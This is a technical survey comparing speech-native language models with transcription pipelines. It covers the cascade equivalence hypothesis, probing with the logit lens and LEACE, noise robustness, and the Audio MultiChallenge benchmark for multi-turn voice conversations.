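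*SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian speech, uses Indonesian sentences with two grammatical readings that only the speaker's pauses and stress can distinguish. If the readings are equally likely, a listener starts with one bit of uncertainty. A clear recording removes that uncertainty and the transcript doesn't, so the surplus is the full bit. In a story about a football match, the word "football" reveals the topic in both the recording and the transcript, so the surplus is close to zero.

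Billa calls a task text-sufficient if the surplus is near zero and text-insufficient if the answer depends on something the transcript drops. For text-sufficient tasks, the cascade equivalence hypothesis predicts that a speech model and a pipeline with the same backbone will give the same answer to each item, even when that answer is wrong.

The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it describes only how much information is available. Two systems can use the same information differently, especially since audio training may have changed the speech model's copy of the backbone. High agreement also doesn't prove that the surplus is zero. A speech model that ignored tone would agree with its pipeline on the Indonesian sentences, even though both would be guessing.

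### Matching the backbone

Qwen2-Audio, a speech model from Alibaba, is built on the text model Qwen2-7B. If a researcher compares it with a pipeline of Whisper and the newer Qwen2.5-7B, any difference could come from the handling of audio or from the newer text model. Billa therefore paired Whisper-large-v3 with the text model inside each open speech model. The pipeline matched to Qwen2-Audio runs on Qwen2-7B, Ultravox's runs on Llama 3.1 8B, and Phi-4-Multimodal's runs on Phi-4-mini. The fourth speech model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is closed, so it has no matched pipeline.

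Two more pipelines use Qwen2.5-7B, a "strong" one with Whisper-large and a "weak" one with the much smaller Whisper-small. Comparing them shows how closely two pipelines agree when they differ only in the quality of speech recognition.

Four of the six tasks are text-sufficient: answering trivia questions, sorting news stories into four topics, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and answering commonsense questions with five options. Billa synthesized the speech for these in six voices. The other two tasks are text-insufficient and use recordings from television. In one, the model identifies the emotion in lines from *Friends*, with seven choices, and in the other it judges whether a speaker is being sarcastic.

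Two systems can both score 85% and still disagree on many items. Billa therefore measured agreement item by item with Cohen's kappa, leaving out the open-ended trivia questions. For tasks with more than two options, Billa also counted how often the two systems gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

### Agreement and shared errors

Ultravox behaved much like its matched pipeline. Kappa between the two was 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 between the strong and weak pipelines. On commonsense questions, Ultravox's kappa with the strong pipeline was only 0.65. Using a pipeline with the same backbone raised it by 0.13, so a good part of the apparent difference between the designs came from the text models.

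When Ultravox and the pipeline built on the same language model both misjudged a news topic, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. In 81% of these joint errors, the speech had been transcribed correctly and the language model misclassified the story. For example, both systems filed a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft under business instead of technology. Other shared errors began with a mishearing. In a commonsense question about a "mountie" at a subway, both systems heard "Amante", missed the clue to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

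Billa compares the 96% with a chance level of 33%, which is too low because it assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the three remaining topics. Business is the natural mistake for a story about a technology company, so two unrelated systems would often both make it. The finding that pairs with matched backbones shared more errors than mismatched pairs is better evidence.

Qwen2-Audio diverged from its pipeline, with a kappa between 0.54 and 0.85 on the three tasks. On sentiment, kappa fell from 0.62 to 0.54 when the pipeline used the matched backbone. A kappa of 0.54 is close to what unrelated errors would produce. If two systems are each right on 85% of a balanced two-way task and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items, for a kappa of 0.49. Qwen2-Audio is therefore a counterexample to the strict form of the hypothesis. Billa treats equivalence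 as a spectrum, with Ultravox near one end.

The accuracy scores, in percent, show little advantage for the open speech models:

| System | Emotion | Sarcasm | Commonsense | News topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pipeline (Whisper-large and Qwen2.5-7B) | 51.8 | 60.0 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Ultravox | 39.8 | 57.7 | 70.5 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6 | 52.8 | 62.8 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
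| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2 | 61.0 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9 | 68.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 89.7 |

Access to the voice should help most on emotion and sarcasm, but the open models trailed the strong pipeline by 8 to 22 points on emotion. On sarcasm, the only open model to beat it was Phi-4-Multimodal, by one point, or about seven clips. Gemini tied with the pipeline on emotion and led it by eight points on sarcasm, but Gemini is a different and probably stronger language model, so its lead may not come from access to the voice. By Billa's argument, the open models' deficits also come partly from their backbones, because the pipeline in the table doesn't use the same language model as any of them.

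The television clips are a weak test of listening. The pipeline receives only words and still picks the right emotion out of seven about half the time, so the scripts (or an uneven mix of labels) must make many answers guessable without the audio. Kappa between Ultravox and its matched pipeline dropped to 0.52 on emotion and 0.55 on sarcasm, as the hypothesis predicts, but these tasks also use real recordings while the others use clean synthetic speech, so harder audio may explain some of the drop. The pattern fits *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), which found that speech models rely on the words even when asked about emotion.

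### When the room is noisy

Billa also mixed recorded chatter into the synthetic speech, at levels down to 0 decibels, where the chatter is as loud as the speaker. At that level, the strong pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on the text-sufficient tasks, while the end-to-end models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on sentiment and commonsense questions. Gemini's accuracy on sentiment fell from 90.4% on clean speech to 80.2%, and it went from leading the pipeline by 2.0 points to trailing it by 5.6. Billa attributes the pipeline's smaller losses to Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio.

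The information formula gives a reason to expect the opposite. Noise corrupts the transcript, which lowers $I(T;Y)$, but the recording may still contain clues missing from the transcript. A speech model could then outperform its pipeline on a task that was text-sufficient in a quiet room.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found this with a different speech model, Qwen2.5-Omni, in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. They compared it with a pipeline of Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2.5 of the same size, fine-tuned both on the same written examples, and added babble from the same noise collection that Billa used. One task was to identify the intent behind a home-assistant command. Given perfect transcripts, the two 7-billion-parameter systems scored 91.6% and 91.2%, so the text models were well matched. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 86.0% and the pipeline 82.0% from clean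 speech, 59.5% and 50.7% with babble at 5 decibels, and 33.3% and 26.1% with babble at 0 decibels.

In one example, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", so the pipeline tried to deactivate the feet, while the speech model turned down the heat. But when a user asked for rap music, the speech model recorded "rock", although Whisper had transcribed the request perfectly. Across the tests, the speech model had little or no advantage on details such as names and dates. It was about 20% faster than the pipeline, however, contrary to Billa's remark that pipelines offer lower delay.

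Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, got a similar result on 1,500 synthesized Korean questions about written passages. Qwen2.5-Omni gave the exact answer to 76.1% of clean questions, and its approximate pipeline counterpart to 72.3%. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, where the noise is much louder than the speaker, these scores fell to 55.5% and 45.6%. Telling the text model that the question might contain transcription errors did not reliably help.

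Both studies involved the same two researchers and one family of speech models, so they are not independent replications. All three studies used Whisper-large-v3 in their main pipelines, so differences in the speech models and tasks are likely reasons for the conflict. A transcript with a few wrong words may still be enough to answer Billa's topic and sentiment questions, but not to recover a two-word command. Noise robustness seems to depend on the model and task, and Billa's result doesn't support a general rule that pipelines handle noise better.

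### Reading and erasing text inside a speech model

Two systems can reach the same answers in different ways, so Billa examined the hidden states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it processes its input.

The logit lens is a technique for reading words out of these numbers. Normally, a language model's last step converts the final layer's numbers into a choice of word. Billa applied that step to earlier layers too, mostly at the points where the input was sound. The early layers yielded almost nothing. By layer 31, the last one examined, 34% of Ultravox's output matched the transcript. For example, "House of Commons on April 27th 1992" came out as "the House of Commons in July". Qwen2-Audio peaked at 23%, with output in fragments from several languages.

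Billa gave the text extracted by the logit lens to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B to test whether that text was enough to explain Ultravox's answers. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox as well as the Whisper pipeline did, with a kappa of 0.94. Kappa was only 0.14 on sentiment and 0.25 on commonsense questions. A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. Ultravox got 84% of the sentiment items right, so its hidden states must contain more than the logit lens can extract.

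Billa then removed the text information from the hidden states with LEACE, a method that deletes the directions from which a linear classifier could predict a given property. In the most destructive version, Billa fitted LEACE to labels for the first word of each utterance and applied it at nine layers. Accuracy fell to between 0.0% and 0.3% for both models on all five classification tasks. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's news score only from 82.9% to 78.9%. Billa concludes that the models need an internal text representation to do the tasks.

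The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. A model that had lost only the spoken words could still score about 25% on news topics and 50% on sentiment by guessing, so a score of zero means that the model stopped giving usable answers. The deletion also ran while the model was writing its reply, so it may have damaged the model's ability to write as well as its memory of what the user said.

Deleting the directions for pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's emotion score only slightly, from 40.8% to 37.7%, although both properties could still be partly predicted from its last layers. This result supports Billa's view that speech models keep some information about the voice but don't use it. Ultravox's sentiment score on synthetic speech fell much further, from 86.1% to 70.4%. Billa suspects that the deletion removed artifacts of the synthetic voices in that test.

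Billa's second paper, *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026), argues that a language model trained mostly on text can only use variation that resembles what it encountered in text. In Qwen2-Audio, five directions accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the signal passed from the audio side to the backbone. Deleting them made the model's predictions very slightly better, while deleting five text-like directions that accounted for only 1.8% of the variation made them worse. Extra training on recognizing emotion raised accuracy from 17.3%, about what guessing among six emotions gives, to 61.8%, as one would expect if training is the bottleneck.

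### The same question, written and spoken

Other researchers have studied the gap by giving one model both kinds of input. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, compare a speech model listening to a question with its original text backbone reading it. They trace the shortfall to two quantities:

$$F = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(w \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, P(w \mid \text{text})\big), \qquad M = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(w \mid \text{text}) \,\|\, P(w \mid \text{speech})\big)$$

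$Q$ is the original text model's prediction of the next word $w$, and $P$ is the same model's prediction after speech training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of predictions differ and is zero if they are identical. $F$, forgetting, is how much speech training changed the model's behavior on text. $M$, misalignment, is how differently the trained model continues a sentence when it hears it rather than reads it.

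Cuervo and colleagues trained many versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how much their predictions for a spoken sentence differed from those for its written version (misalignment) and how much of their earlier skills they had lost (forgetting). Misalignment alone accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on spoken questions, and forgetting explained only about 5% of what remained. So the models did badly on speech mostly because of misalignment. Training the model to imitate its backbone's predictions on the matching text reduced both problems.

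This baseline differs from Billa's because the text model reads the original question, so there are no transcription errors. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also included a pipeline. On questions from BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% when it read them and 59.9% when it heard them, and a pipeline using the same language model scored 67.4%. On a spoken version of MMLU, the pipeline scored lowest, at 59.2%, compared with 73.5% for reading and 70.2% for listening. Transcription errors were rare in both sets, at under 5% of words in a sample. The pipeline's poor result on MMLU may have more to do with the format of multiple-choice questions, which a transcript can scramble.

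Most of the drop in accuracy from text to speech on BIG-Bench Hard came from Web of Lies, a task about chains of people calling each other liars. Qwen2.5-Omni got 89.6% of these questions right when they were written and 52.0% when they were spoken, about what guessing would give. The recording contained all the necessary words, so the task was text-sufficient, but the model did not behave like a text model with a transcript.

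Hsu and colleagues also compared hidden states. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, the states for a spoken question came to resemble those for the written one, but the later layers often favored different answers. Out of 1,000 BIG-Bench Hard questions, the model answered 233 correctly only when they were written and 107 only when they were spoken. This is a reason to be cautious about Billa's internal evidence, because a model can build something like text from speech and still reason from it differently.

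One response is to give the language model actual text. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose encoder passes on a written transcript plus a single vector summarizing how the speaker sounded. It had the smallest gap between text and speech among the models compared, and its language model was trained on only about 1,000 hours of audio. The design is close to a pipeline with one extra channel for tone.

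### Newer models

Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks from six existing benchmarks. Their method needs no matched pipeline, since each model serves as its own comparison. For each recording, they had Whisper write a transcript and a synthetic voice read it aloud, which keeps the words and replaces the original speaker. They then computed two gains:

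$$S = O - T, \qquad H = AO - A$$

$O$ is accuracy with the original recording, $T$ with the synthetic reading (here $T$ is a score, not Billa's transcript), $A$ with the written transcript, and $AO$ with both the transcript and the recording. $S$ is also affected by differences between natural and synthetic speech, and $H$ depends on how well a model combines text with sound, so a gain that appears in both is more convincing.

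On 36 tasks that depend on words, the average gains for the open models and for Gemini were all between −0.3 and 1.2 points, as Billa's hypothesis would predict. The models differed more on the other tasks. Some of these concern the recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion or gender, and others concern patterns within it, such as which word the speaker stressed.

| System | Whole recording: accuracy | Gains S / H | Patterns within it: accuracy | Gains S / H |
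|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 / 8.0 | 33.5% | 3.1 / 2.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni, the best open model | 59.9% | 18.4 / 14.7 | 49.8% | 12.0 / 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 / 23.8 | 75.4% | 26.4 / 22.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly uses a lot of information from the recording that a transcript would leave out, so "expensive cascade" describes it poorly. The label still fits many open models, particularly on stress and intonation. *AzeroS* (2026) reports a similar division on older benchmarks, with most end-to-end models trailing pipelines on VoiceBench but doing better on AIR-Bench, where vocal cues count.

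Peng and colleagues also confirmed that a large part of the problem is information the model encodes but doesn't use. In Gemma-4 12B, a simple classifier could tell from the fourth layer which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch, with 97.9% accuracy. The model answered correctly 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the task and given the start and end of each stretch, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

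They then trained small add-ons to the layers where such information faded. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on patterns within a recording rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini's, and its accuracy on word-based tasks hardly changed. However, many of the test questions had the same formats as the training questions. On seven conversational emotion and sarcasm tasks with unfamiliar formats, Qwen2.5-Omni gained 4.3 points and Gemma-4 lost 4.1.

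### Answers in speech

Billa and most of the studies above scored written answers, so their results concern listening more than conversation. *S³-Bench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also compared spoken replies, using 1,980 synthesized science questions. A pipeline of Whisper, Qwen3-8B and a speech synthesis program answered 60.4% correctly, judged on the text of its replies. VocalNet, an end-to-end model, got 56.2%, and the newer Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash got 63.6%. The comparison doesn't control for the language model, so the scores don't isolate the effect of speech input.

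The ranking reversed when Liu and colleagues transcribed the spoken replies and compared them with the text each system was supposed to speak. The pipeline's word error rate was 30.9%, against 4.4% for VocalNet. They attribute such failures to strong language models writing formulas and other structured text that the speech stage can't pronounce. A user could get a correct answer from the pipeline and be unable to understand it.

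*Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) applies matching to speech generation by comparing text-only, speech-only and mixed models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data. Models that produced text alongside their speech generated much more coherent content than speech-only models. The speech-only models stayed closer to the original speaker's voice and scored higher on predicted sound quality, while the mixed models came closer to natural speech in their range of emotion.

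## Recorded conversations that test memory and instruction following

Most of the spoken questions in the preceding tests were complete sentences that a synthetic voice read once. People who talk freely hesitate, correct themselves mid-sentence and refer to things they said minutes ago. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tests how well voice systems handle such speech. It contains 452 English conversations of three to eight turns, collected from 47 speakers. There are about 15 hours of user audio, or two minutes per conversation, with background noise and slips of the tongue left in.

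The tested system replies to the last turn of each conversation. A text judge then checks the reply against a rubric that a person wrote for that conversation. The rubrics contain 1,712 yes-or-no requirements in total, just under four per conversation.

The benchmark extends MultiChallenge, which tests text chatbots in longer conversations. Gosai and colleagues argue that reading the text version aloud would not be enough, partly because many of its requests, such as writing code or formatting a document, don't suit a voice assistant.

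### Four kinds of task

Inference memory, with 132 conversations, tests whether a system uses an earlier detail without a reminder. For example, someone who mentioned a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert recipe should get one without nuts. In 42 of these conversations, the detail is a sound or a tone of voice. In one, a user lists her drugstore purchases, including "one of these cool things", while something buzzes in the background. After two questions about escaping from a sinking car, she asks at bedtime how to use the cool thing. Gemini 3 Pro recalled the buzzing and explained how to use an electric toothbrush. GPT Realtime suggested a face mister, and Qwen3-Omni explained how to apply the bug spray.

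Instruction retention (120 conversations) tests whether a system keeps following a rule. In one conversation, the system plays a wedding photographer who must answer every question with one counterargument and one follow-up question. In the last turn, the user asks two questions at once, about video resolution and sensor size, so the rubric has four requirements. Gosai and colleagues print replies from five systems, none of which met all four.

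Self-coherence (83 conversations) tests whether a system stays consistent with what the assistant has already said. In one conversation, the assistant tells a hiker to eat 3,000 to 3,500 calories a day and draws up a food list. The hiker drops breakfast, replaces trail mix and energy bars with apples and oranges, rejects the jerky, and adds bread and cheese. Gemini 3 Pro identified the shortfall and raised the peanut butter to six tablespoons. Voxtral, an open model, correctly totaled its new list at 2,000 to 2,200 calories but did not bring it up to the target. Qwen3-Omni incorrectly described its list as meeting the target, when the items came to about 1,700 calories.

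Voice editing (117 conversations), in which speakers correct themselves aloud, has no counterpart in the text benchmark. People who type can delete their mistakes before sending, but a listener hears both the mistake and the correction, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." In a longer example, a woman planning a boat trip to a resort changes her departure from the 13th to the 12th. She later switches resorts, switches back, and moves her checkout to the Monday before Thanksgiving. All five systems named the right resort, but none gave both the correct check-in and checkout.

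The last example tests date reasoning as well as corrections. The user had said that the 13th was a Thursday, which is enough to work out that the right checkout date, the Monday before Thanksgiving, was November 24. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT Realtime answered November 25, which was right for 2024, and GPT-4o Audio Preview and Voxtral answered November 20, which was right for 2023. All four models had followed the change of plan but apparently used the wrong year's calendar.

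### Searching for failures

Gosai and colleagues partly automated their search for conversations that current models get wrong. A program picks a category, a topic and a persona at random. OpenAI's o3 plans a way to make a voice model fail, GPT-4o writes the user's lines, and a synthetic voice speaks them to either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the voice model responds correctly, o3 makes the next turn harder. When the voice model fails, o3 summarizes the strategy that worked in a short guide for a person.

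One such guide tells the contributor to mention making macramé plant hangers at the start and never use the word again. The contributor then chats about meal prep and parenting, mentions crafts that a child enjoys, and finally asks for gift ideas. The model fails if it recommends one of the child's crafts.

Contributors then recorded their own conversations with one of the same two models. They could rephrase or abandon the guide, and about 65% of the conversations they attempted used one. Contributors read the model's replies as text instead of hearing them. As soon as the model clearly failed in the assigned category, the conversation ended and the contributor wrote the rubric for that last reply. The rubric's requirements had to concern the assigned category, so a reply can't fail for being dull or too long. Reviewers checked each conversation in three stages.

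This process produces natural speech with difficult content, which is hard to get by recording people at random. Because GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once on every conversation in the set, a pass rate of 50% does not imply that a model would fail on half of ordinary conversations.

The selection also puts those two models at a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro still passed 46.9% of the conversations in the final test, partly because only GPT-4o Audio Preview had failed some of them during selection, and partly because a model can answer differently on a second try. A model with entirely different weaknesses would have an easier time, because nobody looked for conversations that expose those weaknesses.

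### Why the history is fixed

Researchers can test a system on a recorded conversation in two straightforward ways. They can play the user's turns in order and let the system answer each one, as in MTalk-Bench, an earlier benchmark with two or three scripted turns. Or they can supply the whole history, including the assistant's earlier replies, and collect only the last answer.

Gosai and colleagues chose the second method because, with the first, the recorded turns may no longer fit what the system has said. If a system tells the hiker to eat 2,500 calories, the hiker's recorded turns stay the same, and the rubric still requires 3,000 to 3,500, a figure that system never gave. The second method gives every system the same fixed history.

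The fixed history also prevents a system's own earlier mistakes from affecting its later replies, although in a real call they might be the main cause of later mistakes. The self-coherence tasks test whether a system is consistent with replies that mostly came from GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because reviewers had checked those replies, a system that has forgotten the rule about counterarguments can copy the pattern from previous turns. Gosai and colleagues suspect that this is why instruction retention held steady or improved in longer conversations.

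The model also receives the assistant's turns as text and the user's as audio. In a live call, an end-to-end model may have to keep track of its own speech as well, and audio takes up far more of a model's memory than the same words in writing. Remembering is therefore probably easier in the test than in a live call.

The number of turns had no clear effect on scores. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba, describes an extended test with 25 to 45 turns per conversation, at least four times as many as the original. The company's new voice model scored 52.2% on the original test and 52.5% on the extended one, while the previous version scored 47.1% and 44.4%. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different conversations.

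*M3-DuplexBench* (2026) tests full-duplex systems with no earlier dialogue, with only the user's earlier turns, and with both sides' earlier turns. In casual conversation, a system called DuplexCascade scored 61.3 for reply relevance with no history and 64.8 with the user's earlier turns. The margins of error are nearly three points each way, so the history made little measurable difference.

### Pass rates and rubric scores

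Gosai and colleagues report two scores. If $r_{ij}$ is 1 when a reply meets requirement $j$ of conversation $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, $N$ is the number of conversations and $N_i$ the number of requirements in conversation $i$, then

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{N_i} r_{ij}, \qquad \text{rubric score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} r_{ij}$$

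A reply passes only if it meets every requirement. One that meets three of four scores 75% on the rubric but counts as a failure in the pass rate.

Gemini 3 Pro passed 54.65% of the conversations and had a rubric score of 82.54%. Most of the gap arises because a system must meet every requirement to pass a conversation. With 3.8 requirements per conversation and an independent 82.54% chance of meeting each, a system would pass about 48% of the time. The same calculation gives 21% for GPT Realtime, which had a rubric score of 65.95% and a pass rate of 23.45% when answering in text. The pass rate is the better guide for someone booking a resort, since a reservation with one wrong date is no use.

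The table gives results from the paper, in percent. "Thinking" means that the model reasons before it answers.

| System | Reply | Pass rate | Rubric score | Inference memory | Instruction retention | Self-coherence | Voice editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, thinking | Text | 54.7 | 82.5 | 57.6 | 65.3 | 41.0 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | Text | 46.9 | 78.9 | 44.7 | 56.7 | 41.0 | 43.6 |
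| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Text | 40.0 | 74.6 | 30.3 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 26.1 | 65.4 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 31.3 | 26.5 |
| Voxtral Small | Text | 26.3 | 66.6 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | Text | 25.4 | 67.6 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 31.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | Speech | 23.2 | 64.3 | 21.2 | 30.8 | 24.1 | 17.1 |
| GPT Realtime | Text | 23.5 | 66.0 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 22.9 | 22.2 |
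| GPT Realtime | Speech | 20.4 | 63.0 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 26.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech | 24.3 | 63.4 | 20.5 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 21.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14 points higher when it reasoned before answering, although few of the tasks are hard puzzles. Working through a list of changes before replying evidently helps even with a shopping list. MiMo-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter open model, gained only about one point from its thinking mode.

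The four models that could answer in either text or speech all did worse in speech, with an average pass rate of 16.8% against 19.4% in text. GPT Realtime dropped from 23.45% to 20.35%, a difference of 14 conversations out of 452. That is within the margin of error for a single model, but chance is a less likely explanation when all four did worse. The judge reads the text that the model produces alongside its audio, so the drop reflects poorer wording rather than unclear speech.

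### Newer scores

Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard includes models that came out after the paper. GPT Realtime 1.5 scored 34.73% in speech and 29.87% in text, although models usually score higher in text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which answers in speech, scored 36.06% with thinking and 26.77% without. The higher scores have margins of error of about 4.4 points each way, so Scale AI lets systems share a rank if their ranges overlap. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro share first place despite a gap of almost eight points.

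In May 2026 GPT-Realtime-2, at its highest reasoning setting, took first place among systems that answer in speech, with a pass rate of 48.45% (*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*). Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* reports that its score on instruction retention rose from 36.7% to 70.8%, which would be 44 and 85 of the 120 conversations. If those figures come from the same runs as the overall scores, instruction retention accounts for 41 of the 62 additional conversations that GPT-Realtime-2 passed. Its pass rate on the other three categories combined rose from about 34% to 40%.

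Alibaba reports 52.21% for Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime and 50.33% for GPT-Realtime-2 at low reasoning effort, but these scores aren't comparable with those on Scale AI's leaderboard. Alibaba graded written answers, and it used GPT-4o mini as the judge because the leaderboard's judge, o4-mini, was unavailable. GPT-Realtime-2 scored higher at low effort in Alibaba's test than at the highest effort on the leaderboard, which suggests that the change of judge or output format added several points.

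### What makes a conversation harder

Models had much more trouble using details that exist only as sounds than details in words. Averaged across models, the rubric score on the 42 audio-cue conversations was 36.5% lower, in relative terms, than on the other inference memory tasks. Conversation length made no clear difference to these scores. Gosai and colleagues suggest that models often fail to recognize the sound, so they have nothing to remember.

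Self-coherence pass rates fell as the user's audio got longer. The average was 33.3% in conversations with up to a minute of user audio, 20.0% in those with three to five minutes, and 13.3% in those with more than five, though there were only three of these. Voice editing fell from 17.5% at three to five minutes to 1.2% at five to eight, on four conversations. Gosai and colleagues did not vary the length of the same conversation to isolate the effect. Users who talk longer probably also change details more often, so the number of details to track may explain part of the fall.

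Every model did worse on instructions that apply only under some condition, such as changing the format of replies after the user speaks a certain phrase, than on instructions that always apply. The weakest open models failed almost every conversation in which users corrected themselves. Gemma 3n passed two of the 117 voice editing conversations, and LFM2-Audio passed none.

### Models that notice a detail and ignore it

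A system that offers almond cake to someone with a nut allergy may have lost the information about the allergy, or it may have kept it but given it too little weight. In *From Awareness to Adherence*, Lee, Kim and Yoon (2026) tried to separate these possibilities with the 83 self-coherence conversations and the 90 inference memory conversations that depend on words.

Their method needs no retraining. They first measure which earlier exchange the model attends to most while it processes the last question. Then they compute the model's prediction of the next word twice, once from the full conversation $C$ and once from $C_{\text{unc}}$, the same conversation without that exchange, and exaggerate the difference:

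$$\tilde{l}(w) = \log P(w \mid C_{\text{unc}}) + \alpha\,\big[\log P(w \mid C) - \log P(w \mid C_{\text{unc}})\big]$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the model's normal prediction. Lee and colleagues settled on 2.5. Suppose "almond" has a 10% chance of being the next word if the model can't see the exchange about the allergy, and 5% if it can. Seeing the exchange halves the chance, so with $\alpha = 2.5$ the score becomes $0.10 \times 0.5^{2.5}$, or about 1.8% before rescaling. The model will therefore probably not suggest almonds for the cake.

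The average pass rate on the two kinds of task rose from 25.8% to 39.1% for Qwen3-Omni, from 26.0% to 34.1% for MiMo-Audio, and from 16.2% to 22.9% for Kimi-Audio. The models must therefore have kept some details that they had failed to act on. Exaggerating the effect of the entire history, rather than that of one exchange, lowered MiMo-Audio's score to 21.0%, so picking the right exchange matters.

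Lee and colleagues chose their settings by testing them on MiMo-Audio with these same conversations, which probably inflates its result. Qwen3-Omni gained the most, with settings chosen for another model. All three models still failed at least 60% of the conversations, and the method doesn't show how many of those failures came from real forgetting. Lee and colleagues used gpt-5-nano as the judge, which differs from Scale AI's, but their self-coherence scores for the unmodified models are within two points of Scale AI's.

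### What a text judge cannot grade

Gosai and colleagues list as a key limitation that their benchmark does not score audio output. The judge agreed with human graders about 93% of the time, but both checked only written words, so the rubrics couldn't test whether a model followed an instruction to whisper or to slow down when reading out a phone number.

Written answers also have an advantage in this test. Gemini 3 Pro's advice on the toothbrush is a numbered list with bold phrases, which works on a screen but would need rewriting to be spoken. Across all models, the rubric score rose almost linearly with the length of the reply. Some rubric items require leaving things out, such as not mentioning leather products, which should discourage padding. Gosai and colleagues read the Gemini replies and concluded that their high scores came from better understanding, not length.

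### Recorded voices and synthetic voices

Recording 47 people is slow, so Gosai and colleagues tested whether synthetic speech could have replaced them. They transcribed the users' recordings with Whisper, had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts read the transcripts aloud, and ran the same conversations with both the recorded and synthetic voices. They excluded the 67 conversations that depend on audio cues or contain interruptions or side conversations, leaving 385.

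All seven models that answered in text did better with the synthetic voice, and the three tested with spoken answers did slightly worse. Gosai and colleagues report average relative changes of +7.5% and −2.5%. The absolute changes are small. The average pass rate for text answers rose from 34.0% to 36.0%. Gemini 3 Pro passed four more of the 385 conversations, and GPT Realtime passed 20 more, by far the largest gain of any system. Among text answers, voice editing improved most, from 30.2% to 33.7%. Gosai and colleagues attribute this to synthetic speech being slower and more orderly than the original.

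The effect could be larger than this, because the synthetic version repeats whatever Whisper misheard, which should lower its scores and hide some of the advantage of a clean voice. It also keeps the words of unscripted speech, including corrections, and loses mainly the hesitation, accent and noise. Gosai and colleagues mention internal results in which synthetic speech helped more when the dialogue was scripted. However, the published figures give little support to the leaderboard page's statement that clean audio "masks real-world failure modes", at least for strong models on these 385 conversations.

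For the report on its own model, *MiMo-Audio* (2025), Xiaomi filtered the text version of MultiChallenge and converted the remaining conversations to synthetic speech, which is cheaper than recording people. MiMo-Audio scored 15.15% on this set when it answered in text and 10.1% when it answered in speech, the best results among the open models compared. Every published score corresponds to a whole number out of 198, so the set probably has 198 conversations.

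On Scale AI's recordings, the same model scores 19.7% with text answers, and Kimi-Audio scores 13.7%, compared with 7.1% on the synthetic set. These scores don't mean that recorded speech is easier, because the two sets use different conversations, and Xiaomi's come from a benchmark designed to make text chatbots fail.

### How much a transcript keeps

Gosai and colleagues also gave text models Whisper's transcripts of the recordings, which is a pipeline without speech output. They tested each of the three Gemini models on both the audio and the transcripts. The table gives pass rates in percent.

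| Language model | 385 conversations, from audio | 385 conversations, from transcript | 67 audio-dependent conversations, from audio | 67 audio-dependent conversations, from transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 34.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5 | 45.2 | 43.3 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 41.6 | 45.7 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
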